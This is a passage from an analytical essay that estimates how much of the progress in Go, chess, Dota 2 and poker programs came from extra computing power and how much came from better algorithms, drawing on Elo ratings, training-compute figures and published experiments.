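| Both networks and rollouts | 2,890 |

Without its networks, AlphaGo was 472 Elo points weaker than Crazy Stone, even though it had 50% more CPUs. Its rollouts contained less hand-written knowledge of Go than those of the best existing programs. Adding the policy network raised its rating by 959 points, and then adding the value network raised it by another 474. In the opposite order, the value network added 620 points and the policy network 813. Either way, the networks account for AlphaGo's entire lead.

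The version without networks left all eight GPUs idle, so the test shows how well the older kind of search would have played on this machine, but not how well it would have played with as many operations as the full version. The test therefore does not settle how much credit the ideas deserve. For someone who owned such a machine in 2015, though, performance on the same machine was the relevant comparison.

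The version of AlphaGo with only the policy network and rollouts supports Brundage's point about rivals. Other groups had already trained networks to predict expert moves, and the best reached 44% accuracy, compared with 57% for DeepMind's. Without the value network, AlphaGo was still 487 points ahead of Crazy Stone, so about half of the 961-point gap came from an approach other groups were already using, though DeepMind carried it out better. The rest came from adding the value network. Zen's later progress also supports Brundage's point. In July 2017, according to the list of matches at computer-go.info, Zen and a program called CGI each beat Chou Chun-hsun, a professional of the highest rank, 2–0 without a handicap.

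The value network also gives a rare direct measurement of compute saved. Silver and colleagues found that one evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts played by one of their policy networks, and used 15,000 times less computation. This compute-equivalent gain applies only to the value network and not to AlphaGo as a whole, because those rollouts were far too slow for any program to use in a game.

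### Could Crazy Stone have caught up with more processors?

To estimate the gain at equal operations, we need to know how much doubling compute improved programs without neural networks. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reviewed tests on three such programs and found gains of about 100 Elo points per doubling, shrinking as compute grew. MoGo's 63% win rate on the supercomputer corresponds to 92 points.

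Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured how quickly the returns from extra simulations fall. MoGo played against a copy of itself that ran half as many simulations per move. On the full-sized board, the stronger copy won 90.5% of games when the weaker one ran 1,000 simulations, 80.2% at 16,000 and 58.5% at 256,000. The Elo gain from a doubling therefore fell from about 390 points to 240 and then to 60. AlphaGo's CPUs each played about 1,000 rollouts a second. If Crazy Stone was about as fast per CPU, its 32 CPUs played about 160,000 rollouts in five seconds, so a doubling was probably worth closer to 60 points than 100.

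| | At 100 points per doubling | At 60 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute Crazy Stone needs to match single-machine AlphaGo | 780 times | 66,000 times |
| Extra compute it needs to match distributed AlphaGo | 4,400 times | 1.2 million times |
| Residual of the 961 points, after giving it 33 times the compute | 460 | 660 |
| Residual of the 1,211 points, after giving it 725 times the compute | 260 | 640 |

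On these assumptions, compute accounts for about a third to a half of AlphaGo's lead on a single machine, and about half to three-quarters of its lead on the cluster. Even the smallest lead that remains after adjusting for compute, 260 Elo points, gives AlphaGo an expected score of 82%. The compute-equivalent gain is much less certain, ranging from 6 to about 2,000, because small changes in the rating gain assumed for each doubling of compute compound over many doublings.

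The residual could well be larger than the table suggests, because that estimate assumes each further doubling is worth as much as the last. Bourki and colleagues describe positions that even a beginner would find easy but that more search did not solve, including races between two groups of stones to capture each other. In one position where the race was already won and the right move lay elsewhere, MoGo chose a good move every time with 1,000 simulations, but only 58% of the time with 30,000.

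Before AlphaGo, Coulom wrote in the forum thread *Go questions* that Crazy Stone would probably still lose to professionals if it ran a million times faster, and that the field needed better algorithms. The best programs then needed a handicap of about five stones against professionals. In his experience, an improvement measured against similar programs was usually worth half as many points against a different type of program, and perhaps less against people. He also expected computers to need another decade to beat professionals. AlphaGo did so sooner, but it did use a new algorithm.

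Thompson and colleagues provide the best evidence that compute played a bigger role. Across 104 results for Go programs since 1990, they find that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 246 more Elo points, or 74 per doubling. Their ratings are based on a European system that counts one amateur rank as 100 points, while a rank is worth about 230 points on DeepMind's scale. At that rate, a doubling would be worth about 170 of DeepMind's points, and the cluster's compute would account for more than the entire jump.

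However, that slope compares different programs. Those running on bigger computers also tended to be newer and use better methods, so part of the slope reflects gains from tree search and neural networks rather than compute. The data also appear to include AlphaGo's own results. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation by citing experiments in which engineers add compute and performance improves. For the older Go programs, such experiments give the lower figures of 60 to 100 points. Even in the comparison across programs, differences in computing power account for only 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess.

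### Did the networks make compute more valuable?

Later programs with neural networks seem to gain more from each doubling. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version of a later DeepMind program, gained about 200 points for each doubling of rollouts, according to its developers. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates in its appendix that KataGo, another open-source program, gained 1,437 points when it went from 8 simulations per move to 512, or about 240 per doubling. The ratings of different KataGo networks form nearly straight, parallel lines when plotted against the logarithm of the number of simulations, as the simple model predicts for versions of a single method.

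*The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, a hobbyist's test by Laskos, comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. After Coulom added neural networks to Crazy Stone, the program gained 168 points from doubling its thinking time on a phone and 147 on a desktop. With only 80 games on each device, either figure could easily be off by 80 points.

If the networks did increase the gain from each doubling of compute, they were a scale-dependent improvement, and their advantage over plain search would have been smaller on 2005 computers and larger on 2025 ones. But the evidence for such an increase is thin. The KataGo tests cover small numbers of simulations, where plain search programs also gained a lot from each doubling, and AlphaGo gained only about 55 points per doubling on its cluster.

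Brundage also argued from AlphaGo's wide range of ratings that if hardware alone can carry one program from amateur to professional level, human skill may occupy a fairly narrow band. He thought the same project, started 10 or 20 years later on faster machines, might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. AlphaGo did cross the professional range quickly. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, the program beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017, 19 months after beating Fan Hui.

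### The jump in years

AlphaGo's jump was modest when measured in years of progress, even before adjusting for hardware. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. At 230 points per stone, the distributed version's lead of 1,211 points equals a little over five years of progress, and the single-machine version's lead of 961 points equals about four. Both fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

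If we adjust these figures for compute, we also have to adjust the earlier trend. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of past progress, which leaves half a stone a year for software. At that rate, the 260 to 640 points remaining from the cluster version's lead equal about two to six years of software progress. The raw figure of five years is within that range, so the adjusted jump may be no smaller than the raw one.

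These conversions assume that a stone is worth the same number of points at every level, and that the average pace since the 1980s is the right baseline. If we used only the slower years before 2015, the jump would equal more years of progress. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have disagreed about the separate question of what a jump of this size implies for takeoff.

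### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. Thompson and colleagues list its rating as 5,135, about 2,000 points above the distributed AlphaGo of 2015. Whether compute explains this second jump depends on which compute one counts.

AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs to play, chips Google designed for neural networks, whereas the version that beat Lee Sedol used 48. Adjusting for inference compute therefore makes the jump larger. At ELF OpenGo's rate of 200 points per doubling, 12 times as many chips would have added about 700 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, though the gain per doubling might well have shrunk before that point.

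AlphaGo Zero took something like a thousand times as much compute to train as the original AlphaGo. DeepMind trained the original's networks on 50 GPUs for about 29 days: three weeks to imitate human moves, one day of self-play and a week for the value network. If each GPU peaked at 5 trillion operations a second and averaged a third of that, the total was about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Estimating from network size and the number of training examples gives a little under 10^20. OpenAI estimated that training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero.

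Adjusting for training compute shrinks the jump, but nobody has measured by how much. Even at a generous 300 points for each tenfold increase, a thousandfold increase would account for only 900 of the 2,000 points.

The original method also probably could not have made good use of so much compute. Silver and colleagues tried policy networks of three sizes inside the full program. The smaller one won 53% of games against the standard middle-sized version, and the larger one won 55%. Larger networks predicted human moves better, but they took longer to run, which left time for fewer simulations. The supply of human games was also a limit. A value network that DeepMind trained directly on them memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions. AlphaGo Zero could generate its own games for as long as the computers kept running, which answers Brundage's question about whether the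 program depended on human data. However, it needed far more training compute.

AlphaZero soon needed only an eighth of that compute, according to Hernandez and Brown, but this was still roughly a hundred times as much as DeepMind had used to train the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

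## What happens when old chess programs run on new computers, and new ones on old?

Nobody ran Crazy Stone on a cluster like AlphaGo's, so any estimate of how well it would have played there is an extrapolation. In chess, researchers can run this kind of experiment, because many old programs still work and their ratings go back decades. Running an old program on a new computer directly tests the third step of the "bought with compute" argument, that the predecessors would have come close with as much compute.

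Paul Christiano proposed an experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers* (2021) to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean result. In the first of two matches, the old program runs on the hardware of its own day, and the experimenter cuts the new program's compute until the two are equally strong. In the second, the new program runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter gives the old program more compute until it catches up.

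In Christiano's illustration, the new program needs 1% of the old machine's compute to win, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 100 on old hardware and 10,000 on new hardware. The first figure measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on. The second also includes adaptation to faster machines, which adds another factor of 100.

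### The Swedish record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept its rating list from 1984 to 2023. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) rates 391 combinations of program and machine, based on 153,481 games. Its leader, Stockfish 11, is rated 3,558, compared with 1,631 for the first leader in 1984, so the record rose by about 54 points a year. AI Impacts treated this growth as linear and found no jump equal to ten years of progress, only one equal to four years, in 2008.

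The SSDF tested programs on standard hardware but changed the standard several times. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) describes six machines, from a 90 MHz Pentium to an eight-core Ryzen. The steady rise therefore reflects both better programs and faster computers. Fortunately, the association tested some programs on more than one machine, including the one behind the 2008 jump.

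| Program | Computer | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1, the previous leader | Athlon, one core, 1.2 GHz | 2,923 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | Athlon, one core, 1.2 GHz | 3,072 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 3,194 |

The new program gained 149 points on the old computer, and moving it to the new computer added 122, so the change of computer explains about 45% of the jump. Given the margins of error on the ratings, either part could be off by about 40 points. Grace found large jumps at about the same time in two other lists that had not changed their hardware. This counts against a comment by LessWrong user hippke, on one of his own chess experiments, that dismissed the jump as an artefact of the Swedish list.

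At Grace's rate of 50 points a year, the whole 271-point jump is a little over four years ahead of trend, after subtracting the year since the previous record. The 149 points from software are about three to five years ahead of the software trend, depending on whether software had supplied two-thirds or half of the earlier gains. As with AlphaGo, removing compute from both the jump and the trend leaves a discontinuity of about the same length.

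### How much did faster machines add?

The next table extends this comparison to the whole list, averaging the gains of programs that the SSDF rated both before and after each change of machine.

| Change of computer | Programs rated on both | Average gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium 90 MHz to Pentium 200 MHz | 5 | 79 |
| Pentium 200 MHz to K6-2 450 MHz | 5 | 69 |
| K6-2 450 MHz to Athlon 1.2 GHz | 13 | 90 |
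| Athlon 1.2 GHz to Q6600, four cores | 6 | 116 |
| Q6600 to Ryzen 1800X, eight cores | 12 | 45 |

The hardware gains add up to about 400 points. The record rose by 1,217 points between Rebel 8, the leader in 1996, on the slowest of these machines and Stockfish 11 on the fastest, so hardware supplied about a third of the increase. It supplied about 41% of the gain up to Deep Rybka 3 on the Q6600, but only 12% after that.

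Grace estimated in 2013 that hardware accounted for about half of all progress in computer chess, but called the evidence very noisy. Some of that evidence came from Ken Thompson, who in the 1970s had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different search depths. Each extra level of search added about 200 points to ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer to higher ratings. Searching one level deeper required about six times the speed, so doubling the speed added roughly 77 points in that range.

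The computer chess researchers David Levy and Monty Newborn noted that the best programs between 1978 and 1989 had also gained 200 points for each extra level of search that faster hardware allowed. Grace pointed out that if speed explained all of this, software had hardly improved in 11 years, which seemed implausible. Hardware had smaller effects in more recent comparisons. Doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points. The SSDF changed machines in 2008, and after adjusting for the extra processors and a newer operating system, doubling the processor's speed added only 0 to 30 points.

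In the SSDF figures up to 2008, hardware's share of the improvement is close to Grace's estimate of half. The share over the whole period is lower, mostly because programs kept improving after 2008 but gained little from the move to the next machine.

### Old programs on faster machines

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke took up Christiano's challenge using Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish is free and has long been one of the strongest chess programs. Between those years, a good home computer's processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, going from 10 million positions a second to 78 million.

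With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, half of the 379 points separating it from Stockfish 13 on a rating list that includes many different programs. In the Stockfish team's own tests, in which versions of the program play only each other, the gap was 631 points, and 189 points is 30% of that. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13.

hippke concluded that compute explains 30–50% of progress in chess and algorithms explain the rest. This overstates the share of compute. Both gaps come from tests on equal hardware, so they measure the gain from software alone, and the 189 points from hardware come on top. Adding them gives compute 23–33% of the total. Counting doublings gives a similar answer: hardware supplied three and software the equivalent of five, so compute's share is three-eighths.

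All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the result might differ at tournament speed. The Swedish list has a similar case at a slower pace. Deep Fritz 8 gained 119 points when the SSDF moved it from the Athlon to the four-core machine, which closed 29% of the gap to Deep Rybka 3 on the new machine and left it 294 points behind. In both cases, the older program improved with more compute but did not come close to the newer one.

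Christiano had hoped for a comparison spanning more years, with an engine from 2000 or earlier. hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 14, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Rebel's listed rating on a 1990s machine is 2,415, and that of the slightly older Stockfish 13 is 3,544. With those ratings, Rebel would be expected to draw about one game in 2,200, so measuring the difference in strength would take very many games. hippke was on holiday without a fast computer and stopped there. Modern hardware did not make Rebel competitive, but the test could not measure how much it helped.

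### New programs on slower machines

Testing a new program on an old computer is easier, because the experimenter only has to slow the program down. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8 (2016) and played each setting against the next slower one.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
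|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 24 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 76 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 179 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 268 |

The relation is far from the straight line of the simple model. Cutting compute 128-fold from the top row lowers the rating by 325 points, but a further 32-fold cut lowers it by 1,074. These losses are probably too large throughout, since hippke's comparison of Stockfish versions also found that a program's games against itself exaggerate differences. Some of the flattening at the top may come from the limit set by perfect play, near which neither more compute nor better software can add many points. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post by Ed Felten for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3,600.

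In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Garry Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, on a 486 processor from 1994. The later post gives 1997, though its own figures fit the earlier date better. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds the test allowed per move, which corresponds to a rating of nearly 3,000. Ordinary PC programs didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so better software was worth around ten years of hardware progress.

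### Why there is no single split

Suppose two researchers measure how much a hundredfold increase in compute adds to chess strength. One starts from a few thousand positions per move and finds a gain of many hundreds of points. The other starts from a few hundred thousand and finds a gain of perhaps 300. Both results are correct, and they differ because the researchers started from different hardware levels.

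The gain from extra compute also depends on the program. According to hippke's comments, each doubling gave Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, more than 70 points until about 4 million positions per move. For Stockfish 8, the gain fell below 70 points at about 1 million. Christiano wondered whether such differences reflect the speeds programmers optimise for. hippke replied that developers test changes in thousands of very fast games but also want to win tournaments with much longer thinking times. Probably nobody tunes programs for less compute per move than the fast games use.

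The machine can even determine which program is better. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, can outperform conventional programs on modern hardware. On a 200 MHz Pentium it would have a rating of about 3,000, but hippke found that Stockfish 8 could reach that level with half the compute. Someone comparing the two on 1990s machines would have considered the neural network a step backwards. This is an extreme example of a scale-dependent improvement, and researchers report milder ones in language models.

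Memory is harder to adjust for. Some people who replied to Christiano thought adapting to larger memories was an important part of progress, since modern programs store far more of the positions they have already examined. hippke estimated the effect at only a few Elo points for Stockfish, but kept memory constant in the 2020 tests instead of cutting it to historical levels. A real 1990s machine might therefore slow a modern program more than these experiments suggest.

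### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, was not on the Swedish list. It had 480 chips designed only for chess and searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, puts the machine's performance at about 2,875 in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999), but warns against taking a rating from six games too seriously.

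The best PC program on the SSDF's Pentium at the time, Hiarcs 6, had a rating of 2,423. If the two scales are comparable, Deep Blue was about 450 points ahead. At 50 points a year, that equals nine years of progress, or an eight-year discontinuity after subtracting the year since the last record. It would have been the largest jump on the SSDF's list, but short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. PC programs caught up nine years later, when Rybka 1.2 passed 2,900.

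Deep Blue looks much less abrupt when compared with its own predecessors. Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the same designers, was rated over 2,650 on the US scale in 1988. Reaching Deep Blue's 2,875 took nine years, a gain of about 25 points a year, which was half the rate of PC programs. Special-purpose machines had been well ahead of home computers for a decade, and Deep Blue continued that trend.

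Deep Blue's designers had also relied on the link between speed and strength. Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* charts earlier machines' ratings against search depth, with a "Deep Blue Target Zone" further along the curve. But Hsu did not think speed was enough, because grandmasters learn a machine's weaknesses during a match. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, the team roughly doubled its speed but spent most of their effort on the evaluation function, the formula for judging positions. Two six-game matches are too few to show which change mattered more.

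Adjusting for the number of positions searched seems to remove Deep Blue's entire 450-point lead. According to Hsu, the fastest commercial program on a PC searched about as quickly as one of his chips running at 7–14% of normal speed, which works out to 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second. Deep Blue searched some 360 to 900 times as many positions, or about nine doublings. Its lead comes to about 50 points per doubling, which is about what other programs gained from extra speed.

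A direct test suggests the opposite. In early 1997 a hardware fault slowed a single Deep Blue chip to about the search speed of a PC, and the chip still won all ten of its games against two top commercial programs. Hsu concluded with 95% confidence that it was at least 200 points stronger, so Deep Blue's chips apparently played better for the same number of positions searched. With a rating of 2,875, the full machine must have lost some of that advantage, perhaps because extra speed brought diminishing returns or because 480 chips are hard to coordinate. Its sustained speed was only about a fifth of its theoretical peak.

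Searching an equal number of positions does not mean using equal compute, though. Hsu estimated that an ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what his chip did for one position. At that rate, even the slowed chip did the work of at least 5 billion instructions a second. A 180 MHz PC processor completing three instructions per cycle would execute about half a billion. The ten wins show that the chip's evaluation was better, but not that it used compute more efficiently.

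### AlphaZero and Stockfish

DeepMind announced in December 2017 that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing itself, had beaten Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. AlphaZero's 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, about two years of progress at the usual rate. Felten similarly rated AlphaZero at about 3,500 and Stockfish at about 3,400.

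Critics said the match was unfair to Stockfish. A reader of Felten's post complained that DeepMind had turned off its tables of openings and endgames and made it play every move in one minute, so it could not save time for difficult positions. The reader thought AlphaZero's true rating was around 2,780, but Felten doubted it was anywhere near that low. The user hippke estimated that endgame tables are worth about 50 points and opening books very little, so the missing tables could explain perhaps half of AlphaZero's lead.

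DeepMind answered most of these complaints in 2018 with a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and could divide its time as it liked. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest, which implies a lead of about 52 rating points. That is similar to the 57 points between Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 9 on the SSDF's Ryzen machine. In further matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time.

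Equal time on such different machines is not equal compute. Stockfish used 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores and the four TPUs.

| Quantity | AlphaZero compared with Stockfish in the 2018 match |
|---|---|
| Thinking time | Equal |
| Positions searched per second | About a thousandth as many |
| Peak operations per second, counting each processor instruction as one | About 1,000 times as many |
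| Peak operations per second, counting each small number a processor instruction handles | About 60 times as many |

The last two rows are rough estimates, which assume that each TPU performs 92 trillion operations a second on small whole numbers and that the processor cores run at about 2.2 GHz. Special instructions let a processor core work on dozens of such numbers at once, but they were of limited use to Stockfish 8. Even with its time cut to a tenth, AlphaZero therefore had between six and 100 times as many operations available as Stockfish. Its wins at that handicap do not establish that it was stronger at equal compute.

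Running both programs on the same processor would make the operations comparable, but AlphaZero would lose the hardware it was designed for. Running Stockfish on a TPU would not help either, because its search consists of many short steps that depend on one another, while a TPU is built to multiply large tables of numbers. Another option is to give each team the same budget for chips or electricity and let it choose its machine. This would show buyers which system plays better for the money, but the result would also depend on how good the chip designers were.

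None of these comparisons includes the compute used in training. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules that had taken more compute to produce than the old programmers could have used. That would exclude nearly everything a neural network has learned. One commenter gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that reaches about 5 dan on an online server using a single processor core and considering one line of play per move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. Judged by the compute it uses per move, KataGo looks like an enormous gain in software, but training it took far more compute than a single core could supply.

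## Was OpenAI Five a breakthrough or a larger training run?

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport, defeating OG by two games to none at the video game Dota 2. Eight months earlier, a previous version had lost both its public games against top professionals. OpenAI (2019) attributed the difference to eight times more training compute. The learning algorithm was not new, which also supports crediting the breakthrough to compute. However, OpenAI then trained a stronger version with a fifth of the compute, and no earlier Dota program was good enough to compare with either version.

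### The game and the training method

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only the parts of the map near the team's own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in that time, whereas a chess game usually takes 80 moves and a Go game 150.

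OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game. It could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items it bought, which abilities it improved and how it moved the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes. It also received data directly from the game instead of screen images.

OpenAI trained the system with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its neural network to favour those that lead to rewards. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. The system played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, earning rewards for winning and for smaller successes such as collecting gold. By April 2019, it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

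Dota 2's publisher, Valve, kept updating the game, and OpenAI kept adding features to the system. The team used a technique they call surgery to transfer what the old network had learned into a new one, so they didn't have to start again after each change. They did this more than twenty times in ten months.

### From the 2017 bot to the world champions

OpenAI began with a simpler, one-on-one version of the game. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), its bot beat the professional player Dendi on stage at The International, the game's main tournament, in August 2017. The team version followed in 2018.

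| Date | Result | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | One-against-one bot beats Dendi | 8 | 7 × 10^20 |
| June 2018 | Beats OpenAI staff and an audience team | 11 | 1 × 10^21 |
| 5 August 2018 | Beats a team of mostly former professionals 2–1 | 35 | 3 × 10^21 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Loses to paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese stars | about 100 | 9 × 10^21 |
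| April 2019 | Beats OG 2–0 | 770 | 7 × 10^22 |
| July 2019 | Rerun, a retrained version, beats OpenAI Five in over 98% of games | 150 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The first three compute figures come from OpenAI (2018), and the last two from Berner and colleagues. OpenAI said the version that beat the champions used eight times more compute than the one that lost, and at the time put the winning version's total at 800 petaflop/s-days, which implies about 100 for the losing version.

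These figures include only the operations that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost of training. Running the network during practice games and running the game itself each cost about the same amount. Even by this count, OpenAI Five used about half as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero and several hundred times as much as the original AlphaGo.

The team results show no obvious leap when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Tripling the compute took the system from beating amateurs to beating former professionals. After compute roughly tripled again, it lost twice to top players, though OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. After a final eightfold increase, it beat OG. During that increase, it won all ten of its listed games against three professional teams between October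 2018 and February 2019.

However, the task changed. Until shortly before The International, each hero had its own courier, which opponents could not kill. These couriers brought a steady supply of healing items, which let the heroes attack almost without a break. OpenAI switched to the normal single courier only six days before reporting the defeats. It did not think the change had caused them, but the versions before and after it played under slightly different rules.

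### How much of the gain came from more training?

More practice accounts for only part of the eightfold increase in compute after The International. The system's experience grew about 4.5-fold, from 10,000 to 45,000 years of play. A few days after the tournament, OpenAI also enlarged the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million, which probably accounts for most of the remaining increase. The team also gave the system new information about the game and new actions, such as paying to bring a dead hero back immediately.

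In OpenAI's tests, the April 2019 version won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International. OpenAI acknowledges that this exaggerates the improvement, because the games used the current version of Dota and the older system had trained on an earlier one. Berner and colleagues measure strength with TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo, on which a random player scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. On that scale, a 99.9% win rate corresponds to a lead of roughly 30 to 40 points.

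The same bias affects the strength curve for the whole run. The rating climbs quickly to about 200, then more slowly to 254 for the version that beat OG, with an upward bend at around 600 petaflop/s-days. The bend comes around when OpenAI added the new way of reviving heroes and moved to a major update of the game. The researchers tested every version under the final rules, so they think the bend partly reflects the handicap on versions that had never trained under those rules.

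To calculate how much of the 30 to 40 points came from compute, we need to know how much compute alone raises the rating. The nearest measurement is in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), which trained networks of seven sizes on one-against-one Dota. The best rating for a given amount of compute rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, except near the top. The fitted line implies that each extra point took about 1.5 times as much compute, so a tenfold increase would add about five points.

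At that rate, eight times the compute would add about five points, and nearly all the improvement would have come from something else. But the rating must rise much faster with compute in the team game. When OpenAI retrained its system with a fixed design, the rating rose from about 0 to more than 254 in a single run, which would have taken about 50 tenfold increases in compute at five points each. Nobody seems to have measured the team game's actual rate with separate runs of different sizes.

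Some of the compute also went toward shortening training rather than improving play. In small experiments covering the early part of training, Berner and colleagues found that processing eight times as much data at each step made learning only about 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same rating took about three times as much compute. Smaller batches might have used less compute over a longer run, although the researchers suspected that large batches become more worthwhile later in training.

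### Rerun

After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a new system from scratch, using the final version of the game, the network and the training program. Training this system, called Rerun, took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used to reach the champions' level. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

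Rerun weakens the claim that eight times more compute caused the improvement after The International. It used only about 1.5 times as much compute as the version that lost there, yet became stronger than the version that beat OG. With the final design and a stable game, most of the extra compute was unnecessary. OpenAI Five's long training history may even have held it back, since Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five levelled off below the strength Rerun reached.

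The fivefold saving reflects more than a better algorithm, though, because much of OpenAI Five's training used rules, items and network designs that later changed. Hernandez and Brown point out that Valve's updates, released about every two weeks, account for part of the extra compute, but that it is hard to determine how much. In the straight-line model, all of this counts as software progress, since b covers data as well as algorithms.

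Rerun's smaller compute total also understates the compute needed to discover how to train it. Its developers had already learned from ten months of training OpenAI Five which information to give the network, which rewards worked and how to change the settings during training, so they could not have started with Rerun. The figure of 770 petaflop/s-days also leaves out small experiments, false starts and any training before the last restart.

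Even with all that knowledge, OpenAI found during retraining that the system could get worse as it learned to use Divine Rapier, a powerful item that was now available from the start. OpenAI had not seen this the first time, perhaps because it had introduced the item late, when the five heroes already shared all their rewards.

The right compute figure depends on whether the question is about repeating the result or achieving it first. A rival copying the finished recipe would need about 150 petaflop/s-days for the main run. The first group to reach that level needed at least 770 petaflop/s-days, and more if we count its failures.

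### No earlier program to compare with

Dota has no counterpart to Crazy Stone or the old versions of Stockfish. The only earlier kind of player on Berner and colleagues' rating scale is a program with rules OpenAI wrote by hand, which could beat beginners but not amateurs. It is rated about 105 points, some 150 below the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG. That gap equals 18 steps, where the player at each step beats the one before it 80% of the time, though most of the opponents used to set the scale were earlier versions of OpenAI Five.

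We cannot use the hand-written player to estimate how much of the gap came from compute, because it had no training to extend and its fixed rules would not improve on a faster machine. We also cannot convert the raw jump into years, because there is no earlier trend to measure it against. Compute explains part of the improvement within OpenAI's own series, but we cannot conclude that the jump over earlier programs disappears after adjusting for compute.

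An older learning algorithm would make a better baseline. Early in the project, OpenAI considered several algorithms besides PPO, including Q-learning, the family of methods behind the Atari-playing DQN. PPO was the first to show any progress. This is only weak evidence that the others would have failed, since an algorithm that does poorly in a first trial might improve after months of tuning and training. But it is a reason not to assume that any reinforcement-learning method would have reached the same level with enough compute.

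OpenAI had expected to need new ideas, such as algorithms that plan at several levels of detail, and was surprised that scale was enough. But most of the research effort went into using that scale. At first, the machines played whole games before sending back data, by which time the network had changed so much that the data were often useless or harmful. The final system sent data after about half a minute of play. In small tests, learning from the same data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of training, and using it eight times could stop the system from learning to play competently. A group with the same chips but without these techniques would have got much less from them. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* credits new features and better algorithms, as well as scale, for the one-against-one bot's performance.

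### Pluribus and Libratus

Three months after the match against OG, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* presented Pluribus, a program that beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em with very little compute. Its predecessor, Libratus, had beaten four professionals in one-on-one games in 2017. The compute figures below come from Carnegie Mellon University, where both programs originated, and the training times come from Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess*.

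| | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Players at the table | 2 | 6 |
| Training compute (core-hours) | about 15 million | 12,400 |
| Training time | two months | eight days |
| Processor cores used in play | 1,400 | 28 |

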